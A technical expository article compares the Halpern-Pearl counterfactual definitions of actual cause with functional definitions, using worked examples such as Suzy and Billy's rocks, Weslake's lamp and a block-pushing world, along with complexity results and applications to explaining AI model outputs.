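# Functional and counterfactual definitions of actual cause: how each picks a minimal explanation, and where each fails

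## What an actual cause is, and the four tests the definitions share

An actual cause is a particular event that brought about a particular outcome on one occasion. General causation, by contrast, holds between kinds of events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) introduces the subject with an example of each. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while the claim that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years is about actual causation. Courts need claims about actual causation to decide who is responsible for a harm, and researchers now want them for the outputs of AI systems.

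Most definitions build on Hume's claim, made in 1748, that without the cause the effect would never have existed. The philosopher David Lewis turned this into a formal theory in 1973. Since Judea Pearl's book on causality in 2000, the usual tool has been a system of equations, and the definitions that Pearl developed with the computer scientist Joseph Halpern are the ones other researchers argue with. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on the account in Pearl's book, and names Pearl's own revisions with Halpern as the most prominent. Nobody has proved that any of these definitions is the right one. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to argue that a definition is right, and thinks the best one can hope for is to show that it is useful.

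*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave causal-reasoning queries to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and deleted one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On one query, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to about zero. So GPT-5.2 answered correctly partly because the query contained the word "hard".

That claim is about one prompt and does not imply that "hard" tends to help GPT-5.2 with causal queries. Testing the general claim would take many prompts and give an average, which could easily be zero if the word decides a few answers one way and a few the other. Actual causation concerns the single case, a question that Halpern and Pearl (2008) call retrospective in *Causes and Explanations* (journal version 2005). They call the question about what could make a difference prospective.

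### Equations, contexts and interventions

To work out what would have happened, this literature nearly always uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that describe how they depend on each other. The background (or "exogenous") variables get their values from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that gives its value from the values of others. A context is a full setting of the background variables. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, the context and the equations determine the values of all the others, which can be computed by working through the equations in order.

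Take two variables, $Y$ and $X$, with the equations

$$Y = V, \qquad X = Y + U,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are background variables. In the context $V = 3$, $U = 2$, the equations give $Y = 3$ and $X = 5$. This is what actually happened.

An intervention overrides one of the equations. Setting $Y$ to 4 means striking out $Y = V$, writing $Y = 4$ in its place and leaving the other equation and the context alone. $X$ still equals $Y + U$, so $X$ would have been 6. That 6 is the counterfactual value of $X$ under the intervention. The usual notation is

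$$(M, u) \models [Y \leftarrow 4](X = 6),$$

which reads: in model $M$ and context $u$, if someone had set $Y$ to 4, $X$ would have been 6. The dependence runs one way only. Setting $X$ to 10 does nothing to $Y$, which stays at 3, because the equals sign here works like an assignment in a programming language.

Halpern and Pearl define causes with a model that already has causal relations built into it. They argue that this isn't circular, because the model holds general knowledge (lightning can start forest fires) and the definition uses it to determine what caused one particular fire. They openly accept that every verdict is relative to a model, and that two closely related models of the same story can lead to opposite verdicts. They regard this as an advantage, since it turns a disagreement about causes into one about which model describes the situation better.

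Much of that disagreement goes away for a trained neural network, at least if we consider only its inputs and outputs, because the network itself is the equation that relates them and nobody has to guess it. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) treats the input variables as causes without parents and the model's output as the effect. An intervention then means feeding in a different input and observing the output.

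*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats a language model's prompt as the only root variable and each output token as a draw from a probability distribution, so the prompt alone does not determine the answer. One can make any single run deterministic again by counting the random draws as part of the context. For "hard-working", it hardly matters how one handles the randomness. If the model is almost always right with the word and almost always wrong without it, removing the word changes the answer under nearly any draw.

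### The but-for test

Under the simplest test for an actual cause, which comes from the law, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred but for that event. In a causal model, $X = x$ is a but-for cause of an outcome in a context if both actually happened and setting $X$ to some other value $x'$, while holding nothing else fixed, would prevent the outcome. *Why so? or Why no?* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple example in which Alice throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle breaks. If she had not thrown the rock, the bottle would have stayed whole, so her throw caused the breakage.

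In the numerical example, $Y = 3$ is a but-for cause of $X = 5$. The cause is the event $Y = 3$, not the variable $Y$.

The test requires only that some change to the event would have ended the outcome. Suppose the outcome is that $X$ is at least 5. Setting $Y$ to 4, 10 or 400 would have preserved it, but setting $Y$ to 2 would have ended it, and that is enough to pass. Passing therefore does not mean that most changes to the event would have mattered. Likewise, deleting the token "hard" leaves a mangled word, and the result does not show whether replacing "hard-working" with "diligent" would also have made GPT-5.2 answer incorrectly.

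The but-for test fails when there is a backup cause. If Bob also throws a rock, and his would have broken the bottle anyway, Alice's throw fails the test even if her rock broke the bottle. The Halpern-Pearl definitions fix this by holding some other facts fixed while the candidate cause changes. Halpern and Pass (2025) summarize this approach in *Causality Without Causal Models* by saying that A causes B if A is a but-for cause of B conditional on some other true fact. The simple but-for test is still widely used, however. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) point out that the "counterfactual explanations" common in explainable AI rely on but-for reasoning, and so miss cases where two causes are each enough for the outcome or where one cause preempts a backup.

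### Four conditions

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) expresses its own definition and its rivals in terms of four shared conditions. Its appendix illustrates them with a chatbot that repeats whatever number the user types. A software engineer takes one of 1,000 possible actions, and only action 500 crashes the bot, making it print 0. Suppose the engineer takes action 200 and the bot repeats the user's number. Was the engineer's action an actual cause of the output?

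1. *Factual.* The event $X = x$ and the outcome both happened. The engineer did perform action 200, and the bot did repeat the number.
2. *Necessity.* There is another value $x'$, and a set of other variables (the witness set) kept at the values they actually had, such that $x'$ together with those values is not sufficient for the outcome. Action 500 would have produced a 0. Here the witness set can be empty, so this is an ordinary but-for case.
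3. *Sufficiency.* The actual value $x$, together with the same witness set, is sufficient for the outcome. Setting the engineer's action to 200 and letting everything else run gives the output that occurred.
4. *Minimality.* No smaller part of the candidate passes the first three conditions. The candidate is a single variable, and its only smaller part is the empty set, which changes nothing.

The engineer's action passes all four tests, so on Halpern's 2015 definition (and on one of Beckers's, which Chuck and colleagues also try) it is an actual cause of the output on its own, because the engineer could have crashed the bot and did not. The user's input also passes, as a separate cause. Chuck and colleagues find the first verdict hard to accept. It makes the engineer responsible for the output if the output is offensive, and an AI agent in the engineer's place that learned from such verdicts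 would crash the bot whenever there was any chance of offence.

The second and third conditions come from an older idea, central to Beckers's paper, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Both "necessary" and "sufficient" can mean different things. In *Regional Explanations*, a region of inputs is necessary for an output only if no input outside the region would produce that output. Necessity in the four-part frame is far weaker. One alternative value is enough to meet it, and the engineer example passes with 1 alternative out of 999.

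Any event that actually occurred passes the weakest version of the sufficiency test. If the event and the other variables are set to the values they already had, nothing in the model changes, so the outcome still occurs. This is why Halpern could leave a sufficiency clause out of his 2015 definition; the other clauses already imply it. The test rules out candidates only in stronger versions, which require the outcome to survive some range of changes to the remaining variables. One of the main differences between the definitions is how wide that range must be.

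Not all the definitions fit the four tests neatly. The two earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions contain a clause that Halpern calls a sufficiency condition, but Beckers cannot see how to read it as one, because it allows the "facts" in the witness set to be things that never happened. The 2009 definition by Meliou and colleagues has no minimality clause because it considers only one input variable at a time, so there are no extra variables to remove.

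When a candidate cause can have several parts, though, an explanation without minimality is useless. In Halpern's example, someone drops a lit cigarette and starts a fire. Without the fourth condition, minimality, dropping the cigarette and sneezing is also a cause of the fire. Now suppose a prompt has 20 words and changing one of them changes the answer. Every set of words that contains this one passes the other three conditions, because we can change that word and leave the others as they were. There are $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ such sets. The largest is the entire prompt, which explains only that the model gave this answer because it received this input, and the same is true of every output of any model.

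Minimality appeals to people who want to explain neural networks. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses Halpern's 2015 definition to identify a minimal cause of one observed event. But minimality in this sense only removes unnecessary parts from a candidate cause. It doesn't limit how many separate causes an outcome may have, and it gives no reason to prefer the user's input to the engineer's restraint.

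### What "counterfactual" and "functional" mean here

Both families of definitions use counterfactuals, so their names overstate the difference between them. "Counterfactual" definitions, meaning the Halpern-Pearl family, rest on the necessity condition, which requires that the outcome go away when the event is changed and some other facts are held fixed. "Functional" definitions add a condition on how the outcome behaves as a function, either over a region of states or over the inputs.

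Chuck and colleagues' definition, functional actual cause (FAC), keeps Halpern's necessity clause nearly unchanged. For sufficiency, FAC requires that the observed state lie in a region where the outcome depends only on the variables named as the cause. For minimality, it sums a penalty over all states instead of checking one candidate at one state. The extra conditions are meant to rule out causes like the engineer, whose choice makes no difference in nearly all possible states.

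The other functional definition comes from Meliou and colleagues, who wanted to explain why a database query returned the rows it did. Their "functional cause" is an input whose role can be read from the formula that computes the outcome from the inputs. The definition also has a counterfactual condition that flipping the candidate, possibly along with some other inputs, must change the result. Both functional definitions build on Halpern and Pearl, but they have little else in common except the word "functional", and they disagree on even the simplest cases. Meliou and colleagues prove that every but-for cause is a functional cause. An engineer modeled with a single yes-or-no variable, crash or no crash, would therefore remain a cause of the chatbot's output under their definition, while FAC can reject a but-for cause and was designed to do so.

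## Counterfactual definitions: dependence with other facts held fixed

The three Halpern-Pearl definitions differ mainly in which variables we may hold fixed, and at which values, while we change the candidate cause. Researchers test all three on the same story. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Most people call Suzy's throw a cause of the shattering, but not Billy's. The but-for test counts neither throw as a cause, because the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown.

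The usual model has five variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. $ST$ and $BT$ stand for Suzy and Billy throwing, $SH$ and $BH$ for their rocks hitting the intact bottle, and $BS$ for the bottle shattering. The context fixes who throws, and the other equations are

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". When both throw, $SH = 1$, $BH = 0$ and $BS = 1$. Now set $ST$ to 0. Suzy's rock no longer hits, so $SH = 0$. Nothing stops Billy's rock any more, so $BH$ changes to 1, and $BS$ stays at 1.

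A simpler model would leave out the hits and just have $BS = ST \vee BT$. Swapping Suzy and Billy would leave this model unchanged, so no definition could tell them apart. Halpern and Pearl conclude more generally that to argue that one candidate preempted another, we need a variable whose value depends on which of them was the real cause. They compare it to evidence in court, where a bullet's entry from the left shows which of two gunmen fired it.

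One might object that $SH$ and $BH$ write the answer into the model by hand. Halpern and Pearl reply with a version that has no such variables. At each time $i$, $T_i$ records whether someone throws, $H_i$ whether a rock hits, and $BS_i$ whether the bottle is in pieces:

$$H_i = T_i \wedge \neg BS_{i-1}, \qquad BS_i = BS_{i-1} \vee H_i.$$

The same two rules apply at every time and to every thrower. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause and Billy's doesn't. This mostly answers the objection, because Suzy's only advantage now is that she threw first, which is part of the story.

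In 1973, Lewis instead counted C as a cause of E if a chain of events links them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. As Halpern and Pearl point out, no such chain runs from Suzy's throw to the broken bottle. Her hit depends on her throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on her hit, because Billy's rock was on its way.

Chains also make causation transitive, and Halpern and Pearl give a medical story in which that seems wrong. Billy has a serious but nonfatal disease. A doctor treats him on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor doesn't. One dose cures him, but two would kill him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to do nothing, and this inaction caused Billy to be alive on Wednesday. Yet Monday's treatment didn't cause him to be alive, because without it he would have been treated on Tuesday and lived.

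### The 2001 version: other variables may take values they never had

In their original definition, Halpern and Pearl split the model's variables (apart from the background ones) into two groups. $Z$ contains the candidate cause $X$ and whatever carries its influence to the outcome $\varphi$. $W$ is the witness set. Each letter can stand for a list of variables, since a candidate may have several parts. The factual and minimality conditions are the usual ones. Necessity requires some alternative value $x'$ for the candidate, and some values $w'$ for the witness set, that together prevent the outcome:

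$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w'] \neg\varphi.$$

The values $w'$ need not be the actual ones. This makes necessity very easy to meet, so Halpern and Pearl add a sufficiency check. We return the candidate to its actual value $x$ and leave the witness set at $w'$. The outcome must come back, and it must do so even if we also reset any selection $Z'$ of the variables in $Z$ to their actual values $z^*$:

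$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x, W \leftarrow w', Z' \leftarrow z^*] \varphi \quad \text{for every } Z' \subseteq Z.$$

Suzy's throw is a cause. If we put $BT$ in the witness set and set it to 0, so that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't, and no reset changes that.

To test Billy's throw in the same way, we set $ST$ to 0. The bottle then shatters if Billy throws and stays whole if he doesn't, so without the resets his throw would be a cause too. But $BH$ was actually 0. If we reset it to 0 while Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole, so the sufficiency check fails. No other way of splitting the variables makes his throw a cause.

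Halpern and Pearl allow values that never occurred because they wanted to count each match as a cause when two arsonists each drop a match that is enough to burn down the forest. Neither match passes the but-for test, but if we suppose that the second match was never lit, the fire depends on the first.

They also considered a stricter sufficiency check, in which the outcome has to survive every setting of the witness set and not just $w'$, but thought it too strict. Suppose that either arsonist could instead have called the fire department, which would have saved the forest whatever the other one did. Neither match alone then guarantees a fire, so under the stricter check only the two matches together are a cause. Adding this option to the model changes the verdict even though nobody called. The same worry applies to any definition that requires the outcome to hold across a range of settings,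 because the modeler decides which settings exist.

### The 2005 version: a check on every part of the witness set

Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the original definition in 2003. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun:

$$D = (A \wedge B) \vee C.$$

In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does, so $A = 1$, $B = 0$, $C = 1$ and the prisoner dies. C's shot clearly caused the death, while A's loading of a gun that nobody fired did not.

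Under the 2001 definition, A is also a cause. The witness set contains $B$ and $C$, with their values changed so that B shoots and C doesn't. The prisoner then dies if A loaded the gun and lives if A didn't. Necessity and sufficiency both hold, but only because these changes replace the actual killing with one that never took place.

The journal version of the definition, from 2005, changes only the sufficiency check. The outcome must now come back when we set any subset $W'$ of the witness set to the imagined values and leave the rest of it alone:

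$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x, W' \leftarrow w', Z' \leftarrow z^*] \varphi \quad \text{for every } W' \subseteq W,\ Z' \subseteq Z.$$

For the gun loader, the check fails on the subset that contains only $C$. When we set $C$ to 0 and leave $B$ at its actual value of 0, A has loaded the gun but nobody shoots, so the prisoner lives. A is therefore not a cause.

*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) explains the change as a way to stop the witness set from concealing other causes of the outcome. It adds that the 2005 version gives more intuitive answers than the 2001 version in program verification, where engineers want to know what in the code made a program violate its specification.

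### The 2015 version: actual values only

Many later counterexamples have the same form as the gun loader. An event that made no difference counts as a cause because we are free to imagine a situation in which it would have made one. Weslake's example is a lamp with three controls, $A$, $B$ and $C$, each set to -1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two controls are in the same position. Suppose $A = 1$ and $B = C = -1$. The lamp is on because $B$ and $C$ match, and $A$ seems irrelevant.

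But suppose that $B$ had been at 1. Then the lamp would be on with $A = 1$, which matches $B$, and off with $A = 0$, which matches nothing. The 2005 subset check doesn't rule out $A = 1$ as a cause, because if we leave $B$ at its actual value, $B$ and $C$ match and the lamp is on anyway. Both earlier versions therefore make $A = 1$ a cause.

Halpern responded by restricting the witness set. We may still hold any variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. Necessity becomes the requirement that some set $W$, held at its actual values $w$, and some alternative $x'$ together prevent the outcome:

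$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w] \neg\varphi.$$

This is the only change, and it makes the separate sufficiency check redundant. Halpern made it because of how people argue about Suzy and Billy. To show that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, we cite facts about what happened, namely that her rock hit the bottle and his didn't.

In the lamp example, holding $B$ and $C$ at $-1$ keeps the lamp on whatever the value of $A$. So $A = 1$ is not a cause, while $B = -1$ and $C = -1$ are both but-for causes.

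Now for the two throws. Hold $BH$ at 0, its actual value, and set $ST$ to 0. Then $SH = 0$, and

$$BS = SH \vee BH = 0 \vee 0 = 0.$$

The bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we set $BT$ to 0. We can hold fixed any subset of $ST$, $SH$ and $BH$, which gives eight possible witness sets. In all eight, $SH$ is 1, either because we hold it there or because it follows from Suzy's throw. The bottle shatters every time, so Billy's throw is not a cause. We can't set $SH$ to 0, because variables can be held only at their actual values and Suzy's rock did hit.

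Freezing $BH$ means imagining that Billy throws perfectly at an intact bottle and his rock somehow doesn't hit it. Halpern and Pass admit that freezing variables this way can seem ad hoc, and defend it with an example about loans. A person's gender might affect a loan decision through their salary and through how reliable the lender thinks they are. If we consider only the effect through salary legitimate and want to measure it, we hold perceived reliability at its actual value and change gender. Freezing $BH$ similarly blocks the route through Billy's rock and leaves the route through Suzy's.

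A drawback of the restriction is that some variable's actual value has to reveal the dependence. In Halpern's second story about the lamp, it turns on whenever at least one position has no control in it. With three controls and three positions, the equation is the same as before, because a position is empty exactly when two controls match. But now $A = 1$ seems to matter, since it helps leave position 0 empty. The 2015 definition counts $A = 1$ as a cause only if we add variables that describe the mechanism.

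Restricting the witness set doesn't fix every case either. In one well-known puzzle, Assassin decides not to poison Victim's coffee, Bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and Victim survives. Under the two earlier versions, the antidote is a cause of survival, because Victim would have died without it if Assassin had used the poison. Under the 2015 version, the antidote alone is not a cause, but the antidote and the absence of poison together are a cause. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, though he grants that intuitions may differ.

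In a harder variant, Assassin does add poison, but only because Bodyguard has added the antidote (perhaps to make Bodyguard look good). If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, Victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of Victim's survival under all three versions. Intuitively it isn't, because without the antidote there would have been no poison.

It's worth writing out the equations for this variant. Let $A$ mean that the coffee contains antidote, $N$ that it contains no poison, and $S$ that Victim survives. Next to them are the equations for the bottle, if we take Billy's throw for granted and treat Suzy's throw and her hit as one event:

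$$N = \neg A, \quad S = A \vee N \qquad\qquad BH = \neg SH, \quad BS = SH \vee BH.$$

The two stories have the same equations with different letters, and the same actual values (1, 0 and 1). So a definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must either call the antidote a cause of survival or deny that Suzy's hit caused the bottle to shatter. No choice of witness set will get both cases right. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) had already concluded that causality must involve more than structural equations, and he added information about which states of affairs are normal.

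### Single events, conjunctions and the cost of deciding

Halpern proves that if a single event passes the but-for test, all three versions count it as a cause, because the witness set can be empty. The versions differ, though, in how many events a cause can include.

Under the 2001 definition, a cause is always a single event in models with finitely many variables, as Eiter and Lukasiewicz and, independently, Hopkins proved. The minimality condition therefore only rules out candidates with more than one event. Halpern and Pearl claimed the same property for their 2005 version, but Halpern showed in 2008 that some causes under that version need several events. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues note, however, that a single event is enough in all the standard examples.

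Under the 2015 definition, a cause can be a conjunction even in ordinary cases. In the two-arsonist example, neither match alone is a cause, because the fire still burns if we change one match and hold the other at its actual value. Changing both matches prevents the fire, so the two together are a cause and each is only a "part of a cause". Halpern thinks that what we call causes in everyday language often correspond to these parts.

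Halpern also proves that any part of a cause in the 2015 sense is a full cause under both earlier definitions. To sketch the proof, suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ together are a cause. Then $X_1$ alone is a cause in the 2001 sense, because we can move $X_2$ into the witness set and give it the alternative value it had in the joint test. Changing $X_1$ now prevents the outcome. Returning $X_1$ to its actual value while $X_2$ stays changed must bring the outcome back, since otherwise changing $X_2$ alone would have prevented the outcome and the pair would not have been minimal. The converse is false. The lamp's control $A$ is a cause under the earlier versions, but it isn't even part of one under the 2015 version, because any larger candidate would have to include $B$ or $C$, each of which is already a cause by itself.

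The three versions also differ in how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether something is a cause. To show that a single event is a cause in the 2015 sense, we only need a witness set and an alternative value, which we can check by working through the equations once. This puts the problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers we can check quickly when given evidence of this kind.

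Under the earlier versions, a witness must also pass a sufficiency check that covers every selection of variables to reset. With 20 such variables, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ selections. The question is whether there is a witness such that the outcome survives for all selections. Questions of this form belong to $\Sigma_2^P$, a class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

Minimality also requires checking that every smaller candidate fails, which is the opposite kind of question. The classes $D_1^P$ and $D_2^P$ cover problems that combine both kinds, at the level of NP and one level above it, respectively. A problem marked "complete" in the table is among the hardest in its class.

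| Version | Values for the witness set | Extra sufficiency check | Can a cause need several events? | Deciding whether a candidate is a cause | The same for a single event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Any | Whole witness set, any resets | No | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete (NP-complete if every variable has two values) | Same |
| 2005 | Any | Every subset of the witness set, any resets | Yes | $D_2^P$-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
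| 2015 | Actual values only | None needed | Yes | $D_1^P$-complete | NP-complete |

The result for 2001 comes from Eiter and Lukasiewicz, the one for 2005 from Aleksandrowicz and colleagues, and the one for 2015 from Halpern.

Halpern's proof that the 2015 version is still hard shows that the difficulty comes from the number of possible witness sets, since the equations themselves are easy to compute. The proof starts from the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $X_1, \dots, X_n$ makes a logical formula $\varphi$ true. It builds a model in which each of these $X_i$ copies a new variable $X_0$, and $Y = X_0 \wedge \varphi$. All the variables, including $Y$, are initially 0. To test whether $X_0 = 0$ is a cause of $Y = 0$, we set $X_0$ to 1 and choose a witness set of the other $X_i$ to hold at 0, while the rest change to 1. Choosing a witness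 set therefore amounts to choosing an assignment, and $X_0 = 0$ is a cause exactly when some assignment makes $\varphi$ true.

We don't need to search for a witness set if a model has only inputs and an output, as when we treat a classifier as a single equation. The inputs don't affect each other, so holding the others at their actual values changes nothing. To apply the 2015 definition, we then only have to change the candidate inputs and observe the output, although we may still have to search through many candidates and alternative values. Witness sets matter once the model includes intermediate variables, such as a network's internal units.

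### Beyond causal models

All three versions need a causal model, and a cause has to be a list of events of the form $X = x$. That rules out "A or B" as a cause, and it also rules out causes that involve someone's beliefs. In November 2025 Halpern and Pass published a generalization that works in any framework with a definition of counterfactuals, including Lewis's, in which "if A were true, B would be" means that B is true in the closest possible worlds where A is. They keep three conditions for A to be an actual cause of B:

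1. A and B are both true.
2. There is a true statement C, from some permitted set, such that if A were false and C were still true, B would be false.
3. No weaker statement than A passes the second condition. (A statement is weaker if A implies it but it doesn't imply A. Dropping an event from a list gives a weaker statement, so this generalizes the old minimality condition.)

C serves the same purpose as the witness set. In Suzy's case, C is "Billy's rock didn't hit". If C can be any list of events that actually occurred, the new definition gives exactly the same causes in causal models as the 2015 one.

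The permitted set has to be a parameter because changing it can change which events count as causes. Suppose we also allow "or" statements. "Suzy's rock didn't hit or Billy's rock didn't hit" is true because Billy's rock didn't hit, but it would also be true if neither rock hit. Under the meaning that Halpern and Pass give counterfactuals containing such statements in causal models, that is enough to make Billy's throw a cause.

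Without any restriction on the fact C that is held fixed, the definition is useless, because any true statement A would pass the second condition for any outcome B that occurred. Let C be "A is true or B is false", which is true because A is. If A were false and C still true, B would have to be false by logic alone.

In Lewis's framework, however, we still need some statements with "or". The 2015 definition lets us choose any alternative value for the candidate, but "if $X$ were not $x$" gives $X$ whatever value it has in the closest worlds where it isn't $x$. To recover the old verdicts, Halpern and Pass allow statements of the form "$X$ is $x$ or $x^*$". Such a statement is true because $X$ is $x$, and when we suppose that $X$ isn't $x$, it forces $X$ to be $x^*$.

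The choice of C can also rule out backtracking, meaning changes to things that happened before the candidate cause. An intervention in a causal model never changes these. In Lewis's framework, the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw might be one in which neither child felt like throwing. The bottle survives in that world, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. If C includes the actual context, backtracking is ruled out and Billy's throw no longer counts as a cause.

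Leaving out the "or" statements gives a definition that disagrees with the 2015 one, and Halpern and Pass aren't sure that it is worse. In their example, a man is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the 2015 definition, running away caused the explosion, because one of the $10^{100}$ codes would have stopped it. This is the same problem as in the chatbot engineer example, but with a far smaller chance of success. Without "or" statements, the verdict depends on what he would have typed if he had stayed, so running away was a cause if he knew the code but not otherwise.

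They find the second answer more reasonable for a 100-digit code. For a one-digit code that he could have tried several times, they think the 2015 definition is arguably right, even if he didn't know the digit. They don't say at what code length the better answer changes. They are exploring whether to allow only "or" statements whose alternatives are all normal, or only those with few alternatives.

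## Functional actual cause: regions where a variable does not matter

A pusher stands at position 49 on a line that runs from 0 to 100. A block is in front of it at 50, and an obstacle is behind it at 20. The pusher always moves two units to the right and takes the block along unless the obstacle is in the way, so the block ends up at 52.

Under Halpern's 2015 definition (the modified HP definition), the obstacle's position is a cause of this outcome. The block wouldn't have reached 52 if the obstacle had been right in front of it, and the necessity clause requires only one such alternative. Chuck and colleagues, who use this example to introduce functional actual cause (FAC), point out that the verdict would be the same for an obstacle 3 million meters away. In a room with a hundred obstacles, every one of them would be a cause.

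Another version of the example uses whole-number positions. The pusher and the obstacle can each be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, and the block starts at 500. A pusher at 499 moves the block to 501, a pusher at 500 moves it to 502, and a pusher anywhere else does not move it. An obstacle at 501 keeps the block at 500, and an obstacle at 502 stops the block at 501 if the pusher would otherwise move it to 502.

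When the pusher is at 499 and the obstacle is at 200, the block moves to 501. Of the 1,000 other places where the obstacle could have been, only position 501 would have changed the outcome, but that is enough to make the obstacle alone a cause.

Chuck and colleagues accept that this is technically correct, but object that a list of causes that always includes every object in the room is useless for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. If the agent knew which objects had affected what just happened, it could explore by pushing the block around instead of moving about in empty space, and its developers could find out why an attempt had failed.

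### Regions of states

Intuitively, the obstacle at 200 isn't a cause because it could have been almost anywhere else without affecting the block. To make this precise, Chuck and colleagues consider all the states the model allows, where a state is a setting of every variable except the outcome $Y$ and the background variables. They then look for regions of states in which some variables don't matter.

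Let $X$ be a set of variables, $C$ the remaining ones, and $f_Y$ the function that computes the outcome from a state $s$ and the context $u$. A region is an invariant preimage of $Y$ with respect to $X$, or $IVP(X;Y)$ for short, if every state $s$ in it satisfies

$$f_Y(s_X, s_C, u) = f_Y(s_X, s'_C, u) \quad \text{for all } s' \in IVP(X;Y) \text{ with } s'_X = s_X.$$

Here $s_X$ means the values of $X$ in state $s$. If two states in the region agree on $X$, they have the same outcome even if everything else differs, so the values of $X$ determine the outcome within the region.

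The block ends at 501 in every state with the pusher at 499 and the obstacle anywhere but 501. It ends at 502 in every state with the pusher at 500 and the obstacle anywhere but 501 or 502. Together, these states form an invariant preimage with respect to the pusher, because the outcome varies across the region only with the pusher's position. We can't add the state with the pusher at 499 and the obstacle at 501, because its outcome differs from that of the thousand states already in the region with the same pusher position.

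In the continuous version, if we plot the obstacle's position against the pusher's, the states where the obstacle matters form a small triangle. Everywhere else, the pusher's position determines where the block ends up.

The definition of an invariant preimage doesn't determine which region to use. Removing states from an invariant preimage leaves another invariant preimage. A single-state region is even an invariant preimage with respect to any set of variables, since there is no second state to compare it with. We therefore need a rule for dividing up the states, and in FAC that rule is the minimality clause.

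The division has one region for each possible set of variables, and every state goes into exactly one region. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ regions, though some may be empty. The pusher's world has four regions, for the pusher, the obstacle, both and neither. Any state can go in the region for both, because fixing both positions leaves nothing to vary.

Researchers in probabilistic graphical models have long studied a similar idea called context-specific independence. In its usual form, it means that once certain variables have certain values, the outcome doesn't depend on some of the others at all. An invariant preimage requires this only among the states in the region. Chuck and colleagues acknowledge that others had already relaxed the usual form in this way, and that a 2016 version called local partial context-specific independence captures the idea of an invariant preimage. But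 independence only concerns what the outcome doesn't depend on, while FAC also requires that changing the variables in the cause could have changed the actual outcome.

### Weak, functional and direct sufficiency

How much may the other variables change before we stop calling an event sufficient for an outcome? Beckers gives definitions for several answers, and Chuck and colleagues use two of them as the ends of a scale. (Beckers states each one both for all contexts and for the actual context only. FAC uses the second form.)

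An event $X = x$ is *weakly sufficient* for $Y = y$, with a witness set $W$ held at its actual values $w^*$, if

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x, W \leftarrow w^*]\, Y = y.$$

The weakest version of the sufficiency test lets all the other variables follow their equations, and every event that actually happened passes it.

An event is *directly sufficient* if the outcome occurs whatever values we give to the remaining variables $C$:

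$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x, C \leftarrow c]\, Y = y \quad \text{for every setting } c \text{ of } C.$$

*Functional sufficiency* adds to weak sufficiency the requirement that the observed state $s^*$ lie in $IVP(X;Y)$. The outcome then has to stay the same only under changes to the other variables that lead to another state in the same region.

With the pusher at 499 and the obstacle at 200, the pusher's position is weakly sufficient for the block to reach 501. It isn't directly sufficient, because one of the 1,001 possible obstacle positions would stop the block. It is functionally sufficient if the region for the pusher includes the observed state and excludes the states with the obstacle in the way. Chuck and colleagues divide the states this way, so the pusher's position alone is the cause.

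If we add a witness set to direct sufficiency, both the pusher's position and the obstacle's become directly sufficient. Holding the obstacle at 200 leaves nothing else to vary besides the pusher's position, and the same is true for the obstacle when we hold the pusher at 499. This is why the obstacle is also a cause under Beckers's definition, which is built from direct sufficiency. Functional sufficiency avoids this problem because holding variables at their actual values doesn't change which region the observed state is in.

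In Theorem 4.8, Chuck and colleagues show that functional sufficiency becomes as strict as direct sufficiency when the region is complete, meaning that it contains every state with the observed values of $X$. Any change to the other variables then leads to another state in the region. The outcome there is the same by the definition of an invariant preimage, so $X = x$ is directly sufficient. Conversely, direct sufficiency implies weak sufficiency, and the observed state is in the region, so $X = x$ is functionally sufficient.

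At the other extreme, suppose every state is assigned to the region for the full set of variables. Chuck and colleagues interpret this as an environment in which the outcome always depends on everything. A candidate that includes all the variables then always meets the region requirement, so for that candidate functional sufficiency is the same as weak sufficiency. Smaller candidates all fail because no state is in their regions.

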